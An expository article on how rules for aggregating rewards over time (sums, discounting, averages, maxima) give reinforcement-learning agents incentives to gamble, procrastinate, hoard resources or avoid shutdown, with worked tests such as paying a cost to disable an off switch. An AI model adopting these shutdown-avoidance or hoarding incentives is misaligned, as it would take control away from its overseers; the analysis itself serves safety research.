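# How the choice of temporal aggregation shapes an agent's incentives

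## Rewards, returns and four choices that reveal an agent's incentives

In reinforcement learning and decision theory, a temporal aggregation is a rule that turns a sequence of rewards over time into one score. An agent needs such a rule to compare courses of action, since one may bring more reward now and another more in the long run. The usual rule is a sum, often with less weight on later rewards. Other rules take the average, the best single step or the worst single step. If only the rule changes and every reward stays the same, an agent that worked steadily may start to gamble on unlikely large rewards, put off its work, give up reward to stay switched on or accumulate resources.

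### A robot that collects cans

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its battery charge is either high or low. At each step, the robot's control program chooses whether to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, if the charge is low, go home to recharge. The reward is 1 for each can and 0 for recharging. If the battery dies during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward for that step is −3.

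The control program is the agent, and everything it cannot change at will, including the battery and the motors, belongs to its environment. A step is one round of choosing an action and seeing what happens, and its duration can vary. The reward is the number the agent receives at a step. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, such as "search while the charge is high, recharge when it is low".

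The model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (here the two charge levels), the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving between states, and the rewards. Its defining property is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the robot starts a search with a high charge, the charge stays high with a fixed probability, regardless of how the robot came to have that charge. Sutton and Barto treat this property as a requirement on how the state is described. If old batteries drained faster, the state would also have to include the battery's age.

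### From a list of rewards to one number

Suppose the robot has three steps left and three plans. It can wait and collect one can per step. It can search, recharge and search again, for rewards of 2, 0 and 2. In a third plan, added here to the textbook's example, it can drive for two steps to a distant canteen and pick up five cans there on the third. The rewards alone do not determine which plan is best. Sutton and Barto define the return, the quantity whose expected value the agent maximises, as "some specific function of the reward sequence". That function is the aggregation, which turns a list of rewards r₁, r₂, …, r_T into one number.

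| Aggregation | Formula | Wait: 1, 1, 1 | Search, recharge, search: 2, 0, 2 | Canteen: 0, 0, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Discounted sum (γ = 0.5) | r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1)·r_T | 1.75 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Mean | (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T | 1 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Maximum | the largest of r₁, …, r_T | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Minimum | the smallest of r₁, …, r_T | 1 | 0 | 0 |

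The canteen plan ranks first under the sum, the mean and the maximum. Searching ranks first under the discounted sum, and waiting ranks first under the minimum. The sum and the mean produce the same ranking here because all three plans last three steps, so the mean divides every total by the same number. They can rank plans differently when the plans differ in length.

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. At γ = 1 the discounted sum is the plain sum, and at γ = 0 only the next reward counts. The horizon is the number of steps whose rewards count, which is three in the table. With an unlimited horizon, the plain sum can be infinite, as it is when the reward is 1 at every step. The discounted sum of the same sequence is 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ is 0.5. Murphy's survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024),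 describes the other common remedy for tasks that may never end, replacing the sum with the average reward. A designer can also discount the maximum by taking the largest of r₁, γr₂, γ²r₃ and so on.

All of these aggregations have their uses. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of drug discovery, where the peak matters because the aim is to find the most effective compound, and self-driving, where the worst outcome matters. The sum is the default partly because of the "reward hypothesis", the conjecture that maximising an expected sum of rewards can capture all goals and purposes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the exact conditions on preferences under which the hypothesis holds. Even when a goal is not originally a sum, giving the agent more to remember often makes it possible to compute the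 goal step by step or rewrite it as a sum.

### Averaging over chance

Searches do not always find the same number of cans, so a policy usually leads to many possible lists of rewards, each with its own probability. The standard procedure is to aggregate each list into a single score and then average the scores, weighted by probability. This average is the expected return, and an optimal policy maximizes it.

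The order of these two operations doesn't matter for sums, but for the maximum it can reverse the ranking of two policies. Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) give a small example in *To the Max*. The first step gives a reward of 6 whatever the agent does. In the second step, the agent picks one of two fair coins. The wild coin gives 12 or 0, and the mild coin gives 9 or 7.

If we take the maximum of each list before averaging, the wild coin is better. Its largest reward is 12 on one side and 6 on the other, since the 6 from the first step is still there when the coin gives nothing, so the average is 9. The mild coin's largest reward is 9 or 7, so the average is 8. If we average each step before taking the maximum, the mild coin is better. The wild coin's second step averages 6, so the larger of the two steps is 6. The mild coin's second step averages 8, so the larger is 8. Averaging first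 ignores the fact that a bad flip can't bring the maximum below the 6 already on the list.

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The expected maximum is never lower than the maximum of the expectations, and the expected minimum is never higher than the minimum of the expectations. The wild coin has an expected minimum of 3 (6 on one side, 0 on the other), while averaging first would give 6. Under the sum, the wild coin scores 12 and the mild coin 14, whether we average before or after summing.

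According to Veviurko and colleagues, the first attempt at a learning rule for the maximum, in 2006, mistakenly swapped the maximum and the expectation. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) corrected the derivation, but its rule compares the present reward with the *expected* value of what follows, so it too can fall short of the expected maximum when chance is involved. Tang and colleagues reply that both quantities are legitimate objectives for different purposes. That seems right, but because the objectives differ, "maximising the maximum" here means maximising the expected maximum unless stated otherwise. The expected maximum is calculated by taking the largest reward in each list and then averaging.

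A designer can score a distribution of returns by its average or by a risk measure, such as the mean of the worst tenth of returns. The designer therefore decides both how to combine rewards across time and how to combine returns across possible outcomes, and either decision can change what an optimal agent does.

### Two ways to score a shutdown

When an agent's activity ends, its list of rewards can either stop or continue with zeros forever. Sutton and Barto use zeros, treating the end of a run as entry into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives zero reward. The rewards 1, 1, 1 then become 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. Murphy includes the same idea in the definition of a terminal state. As long as the rewards are aggregated by a sum, discounted or not, the added zeros don't change the result.

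Adding zeros after an agent shuts down can change the result under other aggregations. Suppose an agent earns 1 a step and shuts down after three steps. If its list of rewards ends there, the mean and minimum are both 1. If zeros follow forever, the long-run mean and the minimum are both 0. The maximum is 1 either way, but only because the rewards are positive. If the agent got −1 a step, the zeros would raise the maximum from −1 to 0. A neutral filler would be minus infinity for the maximum and plus infinity for the minimum, but no constant works in every case for the mean. Tang and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the list end.

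The position of zero on the reward scale matters even when an agent sums its rewards, because it determines what shutdown is worth compared with continuing. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a general learning agent, and close variants of it. They compared two definitions of death, one in which the agent receives nothing further and one in which it enters an absorbing state. They proved that the two are equivalent for a reward-summing agent if the absorbing state gives a reward of 0. They also found that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain immediate death if no reward is negative and some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it seeks death whenever an action is certain to lead to it.

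An agent that receives a reward of 1 per step and can either run for five steps or stop after two will run for all five, because its return is 5 rather than 2. If 2 is subtracted from every reward, the returns become −5 and −2, so the agent stops after two steps. In a task that never ends, subtracting a constant from every reward does not change which policy is best under a discounted sum.

This matters in imitation learning, where an algorithm infers rewards from demonstrations and may give them either sign. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, includes a three-state environment in which the agent can move between two states until time runs out or enter a terminal state and finish early. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm that gives every state a negative reward and termination a reward of zero will do well on the second version and badly on the first,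 so its success on the second is very little evidence that it has learned the task. As a remedy, *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) proposes learning a reward for the absorbing state as well.

When rewards are no longer aggregated by a sum, someone must decide what a reward sequence that ends early is worth. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) makes this point about AIXI with more general goals, where interpreting the end of the agent's experience as death requires assigning a value to finite histories. The paper also describes a "perilous" environment that shows how much this choice can matter. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but half the time it ends the agent's experience before the reward arrives. If successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always choosing the safe action is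 worth 1 and always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3.

With a plain maximum in place of the weighted sum, the risky agent still stops at the first step with an empty list of rewards half the time. If that list is filled with zeros, the agent's expected maximum is half of 2, or 1, which ties with playing safe. If the list is left empty, its maximum is minus infinity by the usual mathematical convention, so playing safe is better by an infinite margin. Any claim about how a non-sum agent treats shutdown therefore has to specify the convention.

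### Four incentives and a choice to test each

An incentive here is a fact about optimal policies. An aggregation gives an agent an incentive to gamble if the best-scoring policy gambles in some situation. This implies nothing about what the agent feels or wants. Each of the four incentives below comes with a choice simple enough to work through by hand. In each choice, every possible list contains at least one reward, so the puzzle of the empty list does not come up.

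An agent gambles when it chooses a risky plan over a steadier one whose expected total reward is at least as high. This definition uses the expected total whatever aggregation the agent uses. The test offers a choice between a steady plan that gives rewards of 4, 4, 4 and a risky plan that gives either 9, 0, 0 or 0, 0, 0 with equal probability. The steady plan totals 12 and the risky plan averages 4.5, so an agent that chooses the risky plan is gambling. However, the risky plan offers a 50% chance of a 9, the largest single reward in either plan.

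The next incentive is to procrastinate, which means repeatedly putting off an act and either never doing it or ending up worse off by the agent's own earlier ranking. A farmer who waits for wheat to ripen is delaying but not procrastinating. Suppose an agent gets a reward of n/(n+1) for handing in a project at step n, and 0 at every other step. The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 99. Waiting from step n to the next adds 1/((n+1)(n+2)), which is 1/6 at step 1 and 1/110 at step 9. One more step of polishing always increases the reward, though by less each time. But an agent that never hands the project in gets 0 at every step.

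Shutdown avoidance is giving up reward now in order to keep running later. An agent that keeps running when it loses nothing by doing so doesn't meet this definition, so the test has to make survival require a loss of reward. In the test, an agent earns 1 per step, and a switch will stop it after the present step. It can disable the switch by reducing its present reward by c. If it does, its rewards are 1 − c, 1, 1, 1 and so on up to the horizon. If it doesn't, it gets 1, followed by nothing or by zeros, depending on how one scores shutdown. The aim is to find the largest c that an optimal agent would accept. This may be more than 1, in which case the agent accepts a negative reward now for the sake of later steps.

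The last test is for resource hoarding, which means keeping or gathering more resources than the agent will ever turn into reward. The can-collecting robot does not hoard when it charges its battery for the next search, but it would if it filled a cupboard with charged batteries it would never use. In the test, the agent has a stock of 105 units. Each unit it spends gives a reward of 1, and whatever it leaves grows by 5% before the next step. It can spend everything at once, for rewards of 105, 0, 0 and so on. It can spend 5 at every step forever, because the remaining 100 grows back to 105 each time. Or it can keep waiting, in which case the stock reaches about 171 after ten steps and the agent has received no reward.

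## Undiscounted sums and long-run averages

An undiscounted sum gives a reward at step 1,000 the same weight as a reward at step 1. With a finite horizon this causes no technical trouble, because one can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. The project from the previous section gives a reward of n/(n+1) if the agent hands it in at step n. If there are ten steps, then at step 10 handing it in gives 10/11 and waiting gives nothing, so the agent hands it in. At step 9, handing it in gives 9/10 and waiting one more step gives 10/11, so the agent waits. It waits at every earlier step for the same reason. Delaying as long as possible is not procrastination here, because step 10 is the best available date.

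On the gambling test, an agent that sums its rewards takes the steady plan, worth 12, over the risky one, worth 4.5 on average. It can gamble only when two plans tie. On the shutdown test with a horizon of T steps, leaving the switch alone gives a total of 1, and disabling it gives T − c, where c is the reward lost by disabling it. The agent will therefore disable the switch whenever c is below T − 1, which is 9 when T is 10.

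The agent does best by holding its stock of 105 units until the last step, because each unit it keeps becomes 1.05 units at the next step. With eleven steps, it can collect about 171 at the end. If it spent 5 at each of the first ten steps and the remaining 105 at the last, it would collect only 155 in total. The agent eventually spends everything, so it isn't hoarding, but it spends only because there is a deadline.

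### Ranking sequences that never end

Without a deadline, the sum may no longer rank plans. A reward of 1 at every step and a reward of 2 at every step both add up to infinity. The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on has no total because its running total keeps switching between 1 and 0.

The most common replacement is the long-run average. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines it as the limit, as T grows, of the expected total reward over the first T steps divided by T. It ranks 2 per step above 1 per step, but no finite loss affects it. Suppose an agent gets −1 at each of the first million steps and 1 at every step after that. Its average over T steps is (T − 2,000,000)/T, which approaches 1. An agent that gets 1 from the beginning has the same long-run average, so the criterion gives no reason to avoid the million bad steps, or to start earning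 today rather than in a thousand years.

The overtaking criterion, which the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed in 1965, makes finer distinctions. One plan overtakes another if its expected running total is higher from some step onwards. Here the agent that earns 1 from the beginning ends up two million ahead and stays there. But the criterion cannot rank some pairs of plans. If one gives 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and the other gives 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, with both continuing to alternate between 0 and 2, neither overtakes the other because the lead changes at every step.

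The statistician David Blackwell took a different approach in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it maximizes the discounted sum for every discount factor close enough to 1. In the example of the changing lead, the second plan has a slightly higher discounted sum at every γ below 1, so it is Blackwell optimal. Blackwell proved that a Blackwell optimal policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions.

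Blackwell optimality counts the finite losses that disappear from the average. One can measure these losses by subtracting the best long-run average from every reward, adding up the differences with a discount factor, and letting that factor approach 1. For the agent with a million bad steps, the result is −2,000,000. Marklund and colleagues use the same calculation to define the relative value of a state, which is how much better or worse it is to start there than one would expect from the long-run average alone.

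All three criteria still rank a permanent gain above any one-off loss. An agent that follows any of them would give up a billion units of reward today to earn an extra thousandth of a unit at every later step, because its running total would catch up after a trillion steps. In the shutdown test, it would accept any finite c to disable the switch.

### A project with no best date

Without a deadline, no policy for when to hand in the project is optimal. Polishing it for one more step before handing it in always raises the return, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Polishing forever, however, gives the lowest return of all, because the project is never handed in.

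None of the replacements for the sum singles out a best date to hand in the project. Under the overtaking criterion, handing in one step later is always better. For each discount factor below 1 there is a best date, but it moves later without limit as the factor approaches 1, so no date is Blackwell optimal. Blackwell's guarantee does not apply because the reward for handing in differs at every step, so describing the problem takes infinitely many states. Under the long-run average, every policy is optimal, because a single reward below 1 spread over endless time averages 0, the same as never handing in the project.

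Long deadlines don't approximate the endless case well either. With a deadline at step T, the best policy is to hand the project in at step T. As T grows, the return of this policy approaches 1, but the policy itself approaches "always wait", which has a return of 0.

An agent cannot avoid this trap by predicting its own behaviour, because no fixed pattern of choices is best at every step given the rest of the pattern. The agent does better to wait now if it will hand the project in later, and to hand it in now if it never will. Handing it in at step n therefore makes sense only if the agent, having waited, would never hand it in afterwards. But at step n + 1 it would face the same situation and would hand the project in, which contradicts the prediction. Never handing it in fails too, since an agent that foresaw this would hand it in at once.

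In 1983, the philosopher John Pollock posed the same kind of problem by asking when we should drink EverBetter Wine, which improves forever (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, argue that when no option is best, there is no single answer to what one should do. If the returns have an upper limit, they suggest choosing a large number. For instance, handing in the project at step 99 comes within 0.01 of the limit. If the returns have no limit, even that advice fails, and one can only rank the options.

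They also describe a man in Purgatory to whom God offers two days in Heaven for one more day in Hell. Each time he finishes his day in Hell, God repeats the offer before he can collect his days in Heaven. Score each day in Hell as −1, in Heaven as +1 and in Purgatory as 0. If he accepts k offers and then stops, his total is k, so accepting one more before stopping always increases his total. If he accepts every offer, he gets −1 every day forever. The long-run average rules out accepting forever, because it scores that at −1 and stopping after any finite number of offers at 0. It cannot rule out never handing in the project, because endless waiting carries no penalty per step.

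Arntzenius and colleagues recommend binding oneself to a plan in advance. Without that ability, they argue, even a perfectly rational agent can come to ruin. In their example, Eve may eat any finite number of pieces of an apple, but taking infinitely many gets her expelled from the Garden. If her present choice has no effect on her later ones, taking each piece is better than refusing it, whatever she does afterwards. They reject the view that her whole sequence of choices is irrational even though each choice is sound, because an agent only ever faces one decision at a time. Whichever view a designer takes, an agent that can commit to step 99 earns 0.99, while one that reconsiders at every step may earn nothing.

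Endless postponement can also involve gambling. In a coin game from *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), an agent starts with $2 and can quit at any time. Suppose each heads triples its winnings, while tails on toss k ends the game and costs it all its winnings plus k dollars more. Quitting at once is worth $2, planning to quit after one toss is worth $2.50 on average, and planning to quit after two is worth $3.50. Planning one more toss always raises the expected total. But an agent that never quits is certain to get tails eventually, and it loses $2 on average. If the agent compares only "quit now" with "toss once more and then quit", it will keep gambling until it loses.

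### The button that no one presses

Agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised agents that are part of the world they reason about, has a related problem called the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, imagine an agent whose only goal is that a button be pressed at some time. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that waiting is fine because the goal is met either way. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them presses the button.

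Unlike the project, this problem has many optimal policies, because pressing the button at any step gives a return of 1. Without discounting, the agent has no reason to press sooner, but if it waits, it gets that return only if it is right to expect a later press.

Fallenstein and Soares show that the mistake comes from trusting a successor's proofs. Their agent departs from a default action, here pressing the button, only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. To prove that waiting is good enough, it needs the principle that whatever its successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same formal theory, that theory would have to prove that whatever it proves is true. It would then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent theory of this kind can do.

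An agent that uses standard set theory can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. But it can't approve obviously harmless changes to its own code either, because that also requires trusting a successor. One workaround gives each successor a slightly weaker theory, but an agent that starts at level seven can then rewrite itself only seven times. Fallenstein and Soares consider an endless series of theories more promising, where each theory implies that the next is correct about a limited class of statements. Their version works for a discounted sum, in which steps far in the future have very little weight.

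The paradox requires only that the agent's *model* of its task have no last step, and designers often model continuing tasks that way. It can therefore arise even though no machine runs forever. If the model has a known last step, the argument fails, because the final version has no successor to rely on and must press the button itself.

### Saving without discounting

Economists met the same difficulty when they asked how much a society should save. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, refused to discount later enjoyment, calling the practice "ethically indefensible". To avoid an infinite total, he assumed that enjoyment has an upper limit, which he called Bliss, and looked for the plan that minimizes the total shortfall from Bliss over time. This total is finite only if society reaches or approaches Bliss. Relative value uses the same device, with the best long-run average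 in place of Bliss.

Ramsey's rule is that the rate of saving, multiplied by the marginal utility of consumption, should equal the current shortfall from Bliss. Ramsey credits John Maynard Keynes with a simple explanation. Suppose a family saves z pounds a year. If it saves one pound less, it delays its whole approach to Bliss by 1/z of a year. The family loses the shortfall divided by z, and gains the enjoyment that the extra pound brings now. At the best rate of saving, the loss and the gain are equal.

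The rule requires a lot of saving. In Ramsey's example, Bliss is 8 units of utility, spending £200 a year gives 3, and an extra pound at that level adds about 1/60. A family with an income of £500 should then save about £300, because 300 × 1/60 equals the shortfall of 5 from Bliss. Ramsey notes that someone with a finite life would save less and, if that life were long enough, would save at first and spend the savings later. He also says the most serious factor he left out is the possibility that wars or earthquakes destroy the capital before anyone enjoys it.

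Ramsey's society has a best plan because extra consumption brings less and less enjoyment. In the hoarding test, returns don't diminish, since every unit spent gives a reward of 1. The agent can spend 5 units at every step forever, for a long-run average of 5. If it first waits ten steps, it can spend about 8.1 at every step, and if it waits a hundred, about 657. The steps without reward during the wait don't lower the long-run average, so a longer wait is always better and there is no optimal policy. An agent that always waits hoards an ever-growing stock and gets no reward. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* describes a similar agent, which can tap a reservoir or maintain it for another step, and never taps it because it believes its horizon is infinite.

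In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Tjalling Koopmans showed that zero is the lowest discount rate for which an optimal path exists in his growth model, which rules out negative rates that favour the future over the present. At a rate of zero, he used Ramsey's device, measuring shortfalls from the highest level of utility that the economy can sustain.

A negative discount rate puts more weight on the utility per head of later generations than on that of earlier ones. Counting everyone equally in a growing population has this effect, because later generations contain more people. To show the problem with a negative rate, Koopmans considered a finite period that starts and ends with the capital needed for the highest sustainable consumption per head. The best path makes a sacrifice early on and brings the benefit later. If the period is longer, society can always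 do better by delaying the benefit further, so with no end date it makes the sacrifice and never gets the benefit.

A zero discount rate doesn't guarantee that an optimal plan exists either. *Non-Existence of Optimal Programs in Continuous Time* (Fabbri, Faggian and Freni, 2016) constructs an undiscounted growth model with a unique best steady state. From starting points close to that state, but not at it, no plan is optimal under the overtaking criterion.

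### When to accept shutdown

A summing agent whose list of rewards ends at shutdown should continue if the expected sum of its future rewards is positive and stop if it is negative, taking into account the option of stopping later. Rewards it has already received don't affect the choice because they count either way. Subtracting a constant from every reward can reverse the preference, as in the earlier example, because it lowers the value of continuing but not the value of shutdown, after which there are no rewards to subtract from.

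The agents that Martin and colleagues studied follow this sign rule, although their sums can give different steps different positive weights. Such an agent models the world with probabilities that may add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance of death. The model assigns no reward to death, but the shortfall adds 0 to the expected sum, so the sign of the rewards decides whether the agent avoids or seeks death. If the designer instead modelled death as a state with its own reward, adding the same constant to every reward would also change the reward for death, and the agent's behaviour would stay the same.

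Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety mechanism. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough, so no one would have to specify and enforce a ban on any action. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem.

The sign rule depends on the agent's estimate of its future, which can be badly wrong about death. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying, on the path it follows, falls towards zero however high the true risk is. AIXI can observe its survival but never its death, so each dangerous step it survives lowers its estimate of the risk. But it can go on believing that jumping off a cliff would kill it if it never jumps.

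An agent that maximises its average reward over the steps it has lived follows a different rule. Suppose it has lived k steps with an average of m, and it could live n more with an average of f. Its new average would be (km + nf)/(k + n), which is higher than m exactly when f is higher than m. So it should stop when the future would lower its average, even if every future reward is positive. For example, an agent that got 10 at its first step would stop rather than live many more steps at 5 each, while one that has averaged −2 would continue at −1 per step. Adding a constant to every reward shifts all the averages equally, so it doesn't change the agent's choice.

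Such an agent may therefore choose to end its life after early good luck. Suppose it tosses a fair coin, gets 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and may stop after any toss. If the first toss is heads, it should stop with an average of 1. If the first toss is tails, it can continue until it has as many heads as tails, which is certain to happen eventually, and stop with an average of 1/2. This policy gives an expected average of 3/4, whereas tossing forever gives 1/2.

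The shutdown test brings out how much depends on the details:

| Aggregation | Scoring of shutdown | Largest c the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over T steps | List ends, or zeros follow | T − 1 |
| Overtaking criterion, no horizon | List ends, or zeros follow | Any finite amount |
| Long-run average | Zeros follow forever | Any finite amount |
| Average over steps lived, at most T | List ends | 0 |

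In the last row, stopping gives an average reward of 1 and disabling the switch gives 1 − c/T, so the agent won't give up any reward to survive. If it could live forever, the loss of c would vanish from the average and the two choices would be equally good. If the agent instead receives zero reward forever after shutdown, its long-run average is 0 whenever shutdown happens. It then continues if doing so would give a positive long-run average, so where zero lies on the reward scale matters again.

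### An agent that stays at the means

A long-run average measures reward per step, so an agent may prefer a modest reward it can collect all the time to a large one it can collect only rarely. Marklund and colleagues show that this preference can lead to very bad results when a designer gives a small reward for a step towards the goal.

The example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the means state gives −1, and the goal state gives a large reward M. An agent that tries to leave the common state reaches the means state with a small probability ε at each step. From the means state it can stay or move to the goal state, and after the goal state it returns to the common state.

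Let M be 1,000 and ε be 1/98, numbers chosen here for easy arithmetic. A full round then takes 100 steps on average: 98 in the common state, one at the means and one at the goal. Its average reward is (1,000 − 1)/100, or 9.99 per step, the highest possible. Staying at the means forever gives the lowest average, −1 per step.

Now suppose the designer rewards the means with M/20, or 50, and leaves the other rewards alone. Going round gives (1,000 + 50)/100, or 10.5 per step, but staying at the means gives 50. The agent stays there forever and gets −1 per step by the original rewards. Even a reward of 11 would keep it there.

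If the agent is at the means and has a fixed number of steps left, its best policy under the altered rewards is to stay until just before the end and then move to the goal for the final 1,000. If there is no last step, there is never a right time to move, so the agent procrastinates forever and never reaches the goal, although it makes no mistake under the rewards it was given.

A designer can introduce such a reward by accident. In the example, the relative value of the means is about 979 higher than that of the common state, because the means leads straight to the goal. A designer who judges states partly by where they lead will rate the means highly. Marklund and colleagues model the resulting reward as a mixture of the true reward and the relative value. With the numbers above, a mixture with 2% relative value is enough to make the agent stay. They prove that for any fixed share of relative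 value, however small, the optimal policy is the worst possible one once M is large enough and ε small enough.

They also prove that a common method of learning rewards can produce the most extreme mixture. The method infers rewards from people's choices between short sequences of behaviour, assuming that people judge only the rewards within each sequence. If the sequences are single steps and people also consider what is likely to follow, the method learns the relative value instead of the reward.

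Marklund and colleagues cite a real case from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. The agent kept receiving the learned reward for reaching the rung, whereas completing the level would have ended the game. This fits the mechanism, but their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect their exact definition of a mixture to be too strict for real environments.

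They also apply the idea to shutdown. Suppose people want an agent to shut down, and the learned reward gives it some credit for each step towards doing so. The agent may then stay on indefinitely to keep collecting that credit.

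## Exponentially discounted sums

The exponentially discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, can rank endless sequences that the plain sum cannot. If no reward is larger than R in size, the total can't exceed R/(1 − γ), so an agent can compare any two plans.

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the formula its modern form in 1937 while trying to measure how much satisfaction people get from income, as Fievet (2021) explains in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*. He imagined someone who receives a sum of money, spends it over a period and earns interest on whatever is left. If this person maximises a discounted sum of satisfactions, their pattern of spending shows how their satisfaction depends on income. Samuelson assumed a constant discount rate "for simplicity", and called the assumption that people maximise such a sum "completely arbitrary".

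Ramsey had already used a constant rate in 1928, in a part of his paper that set aside his own objection to discounting, because only a constant rate lets successive generations share the same preferences. If people discounted the next fifty years at a higher rate than later years, then in 1928 they would compare the year 2000 with 2050 at the lower rate, but people in 2000 would make the same comparison at the higher one.

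### The axiom behind the constant factor

Koopmans (1960) showed in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* that a few simple conditions on preferences between infinite sequences imply impatience, at least for broad classes of sequences. In *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) closed technical gaps in his analysis. They proved that preferences satisfy a slightly different list of conditions if and only if they follow a discounted sum, with a single possible value of γ.

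The most important condition is stationarity. If two sequences begin with the same reward, dropping that reward and moving everything else one step earlier must not change which sequence is better. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* gives the example of a planner who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, and so must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31. Another condition is that trade-offs between the first two steps don't depend on what comes later.

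To see why stationarity requires a constant discount factor, suppose an agent multiplies the rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 by weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. If it is indifferent between a reward of 1 at step 1 and a reward of a at step 2, then w₁ = a·w₂. Stationarity requires it to remain indifferent when both rewards come a step later, so w₂ = a·w₃. Each weight is therefore the previous one multiplied by 1/a, which is γ. Weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 violate stationarity. With these weights, a reward of 1 at step 1 is as good as a reward of 2 at step 2, but if both come a step later, the reward of 2 is better. An agent that applies such weights afresh at every step may abandon its own plans. An exponential discounter is time-consistent because each passing step only removes the same first reward from every plan that is still open.

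Stationarity alone doesn't force γ below 1. The long-run average satisfies it too, but fails the condition that the first step must be able to matter. The overtaking criterion fails a different condition, that every sequence must be exactly as good as some constant one. It ranks 0, 1, 1, 1, … below a constant 1 but above any smaller constant, whose running total eventually falls behind. A constant 0.999, for example, falls behind after a thousand steps. With discounting at γ = 0.9, the sequence is exactly as good as a constant 0.9.

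Bowling and colleagues found a counterpart for reinforcement learning, where outcomes also depend on chance. Their condition is that putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ. This γ can vary with the event, for example dropping to 0 when an episode ends, and a constant γ is a special case.

### A constant chance of stopping

The formula also describes an agent that doesn't discount but may be stopped after any step. Suppose it continues after each step with probability γ and gets no more reward once it stops. It reaches step n with probability γⁿ⁻¹, so its expected total reward is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, the same as the discounted sum.

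On average, this agent runs for 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) steps. This number, called the effective horizon, is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. In both cases, the steps beyond the horizon still carry more than a third of the total weight. The horizon's length in time depends on how long a step lasts. At γ = 0.99, it is under two minutes for an agent that acts once a second and over three months for one that acts once a day.

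Some economists discount for this reason. Greaves (2017) notes in the survey *Discounting for Public Policy* that Nicholas Stern's review of climate policy uses a rate of 0.1% a year to account for the risk of human extinction. That corresponds to a γ of about 0.999 per year and an expected future of about a thousand years.

The two readings give the agent different incentives when it can influence the risk of being stopped. An agent that faces a real chance of being stopped gains by reducing it, whereas a fixed γ in the scoring rule stays the same whatever the agent does. Even when the agent can't influence the risk, the two readings agree only on average. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, the discounted sum is always 10. If the agent instead has a 10% chance of being stopped after each step, its undiscounted total averages 10, but a tenth of the time it is only 1 and about an eighth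 of the time it is more than 20. A risk measure could therefore score the two differently.

### Finishing, gambling and staying on

The discount factor determines when an agent hands in its project, how much it gives up to disable the switch, and how much it cares about a distant loss:

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Step at which it hands in the project | 3 | 9 or 10 | 31 |
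| Largest c it accepts to disable the switch | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| Present weight of a loss of 1,000 a hundred steps away | 0.03 | 366 | 905 |

At step n, the agent can hand in the project for n/(n + 1) or wait one step for (n + 1)/(n + 2), discounted by γ. Waiting is better if γ(n + 1)² is greater than n(n + 2). Since n(n + 2) equals (n + 1)² − 1, this condition simplifies to (n + 1)² < 1/(1 − γ). The agent therefore hands in the project at the first step where (n + 1)² reaches the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 the horizon is 10, and (n + 1)² is 9 at step 2 and 16 at step 3, so the agent hands in the project at step 3. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100, which (n + 1)² equals at step 9, so steps 9 and 10 tie. The agent has no reason to change this plan as it proceeds, and it doesn't polish the project forever as it would without discounting.

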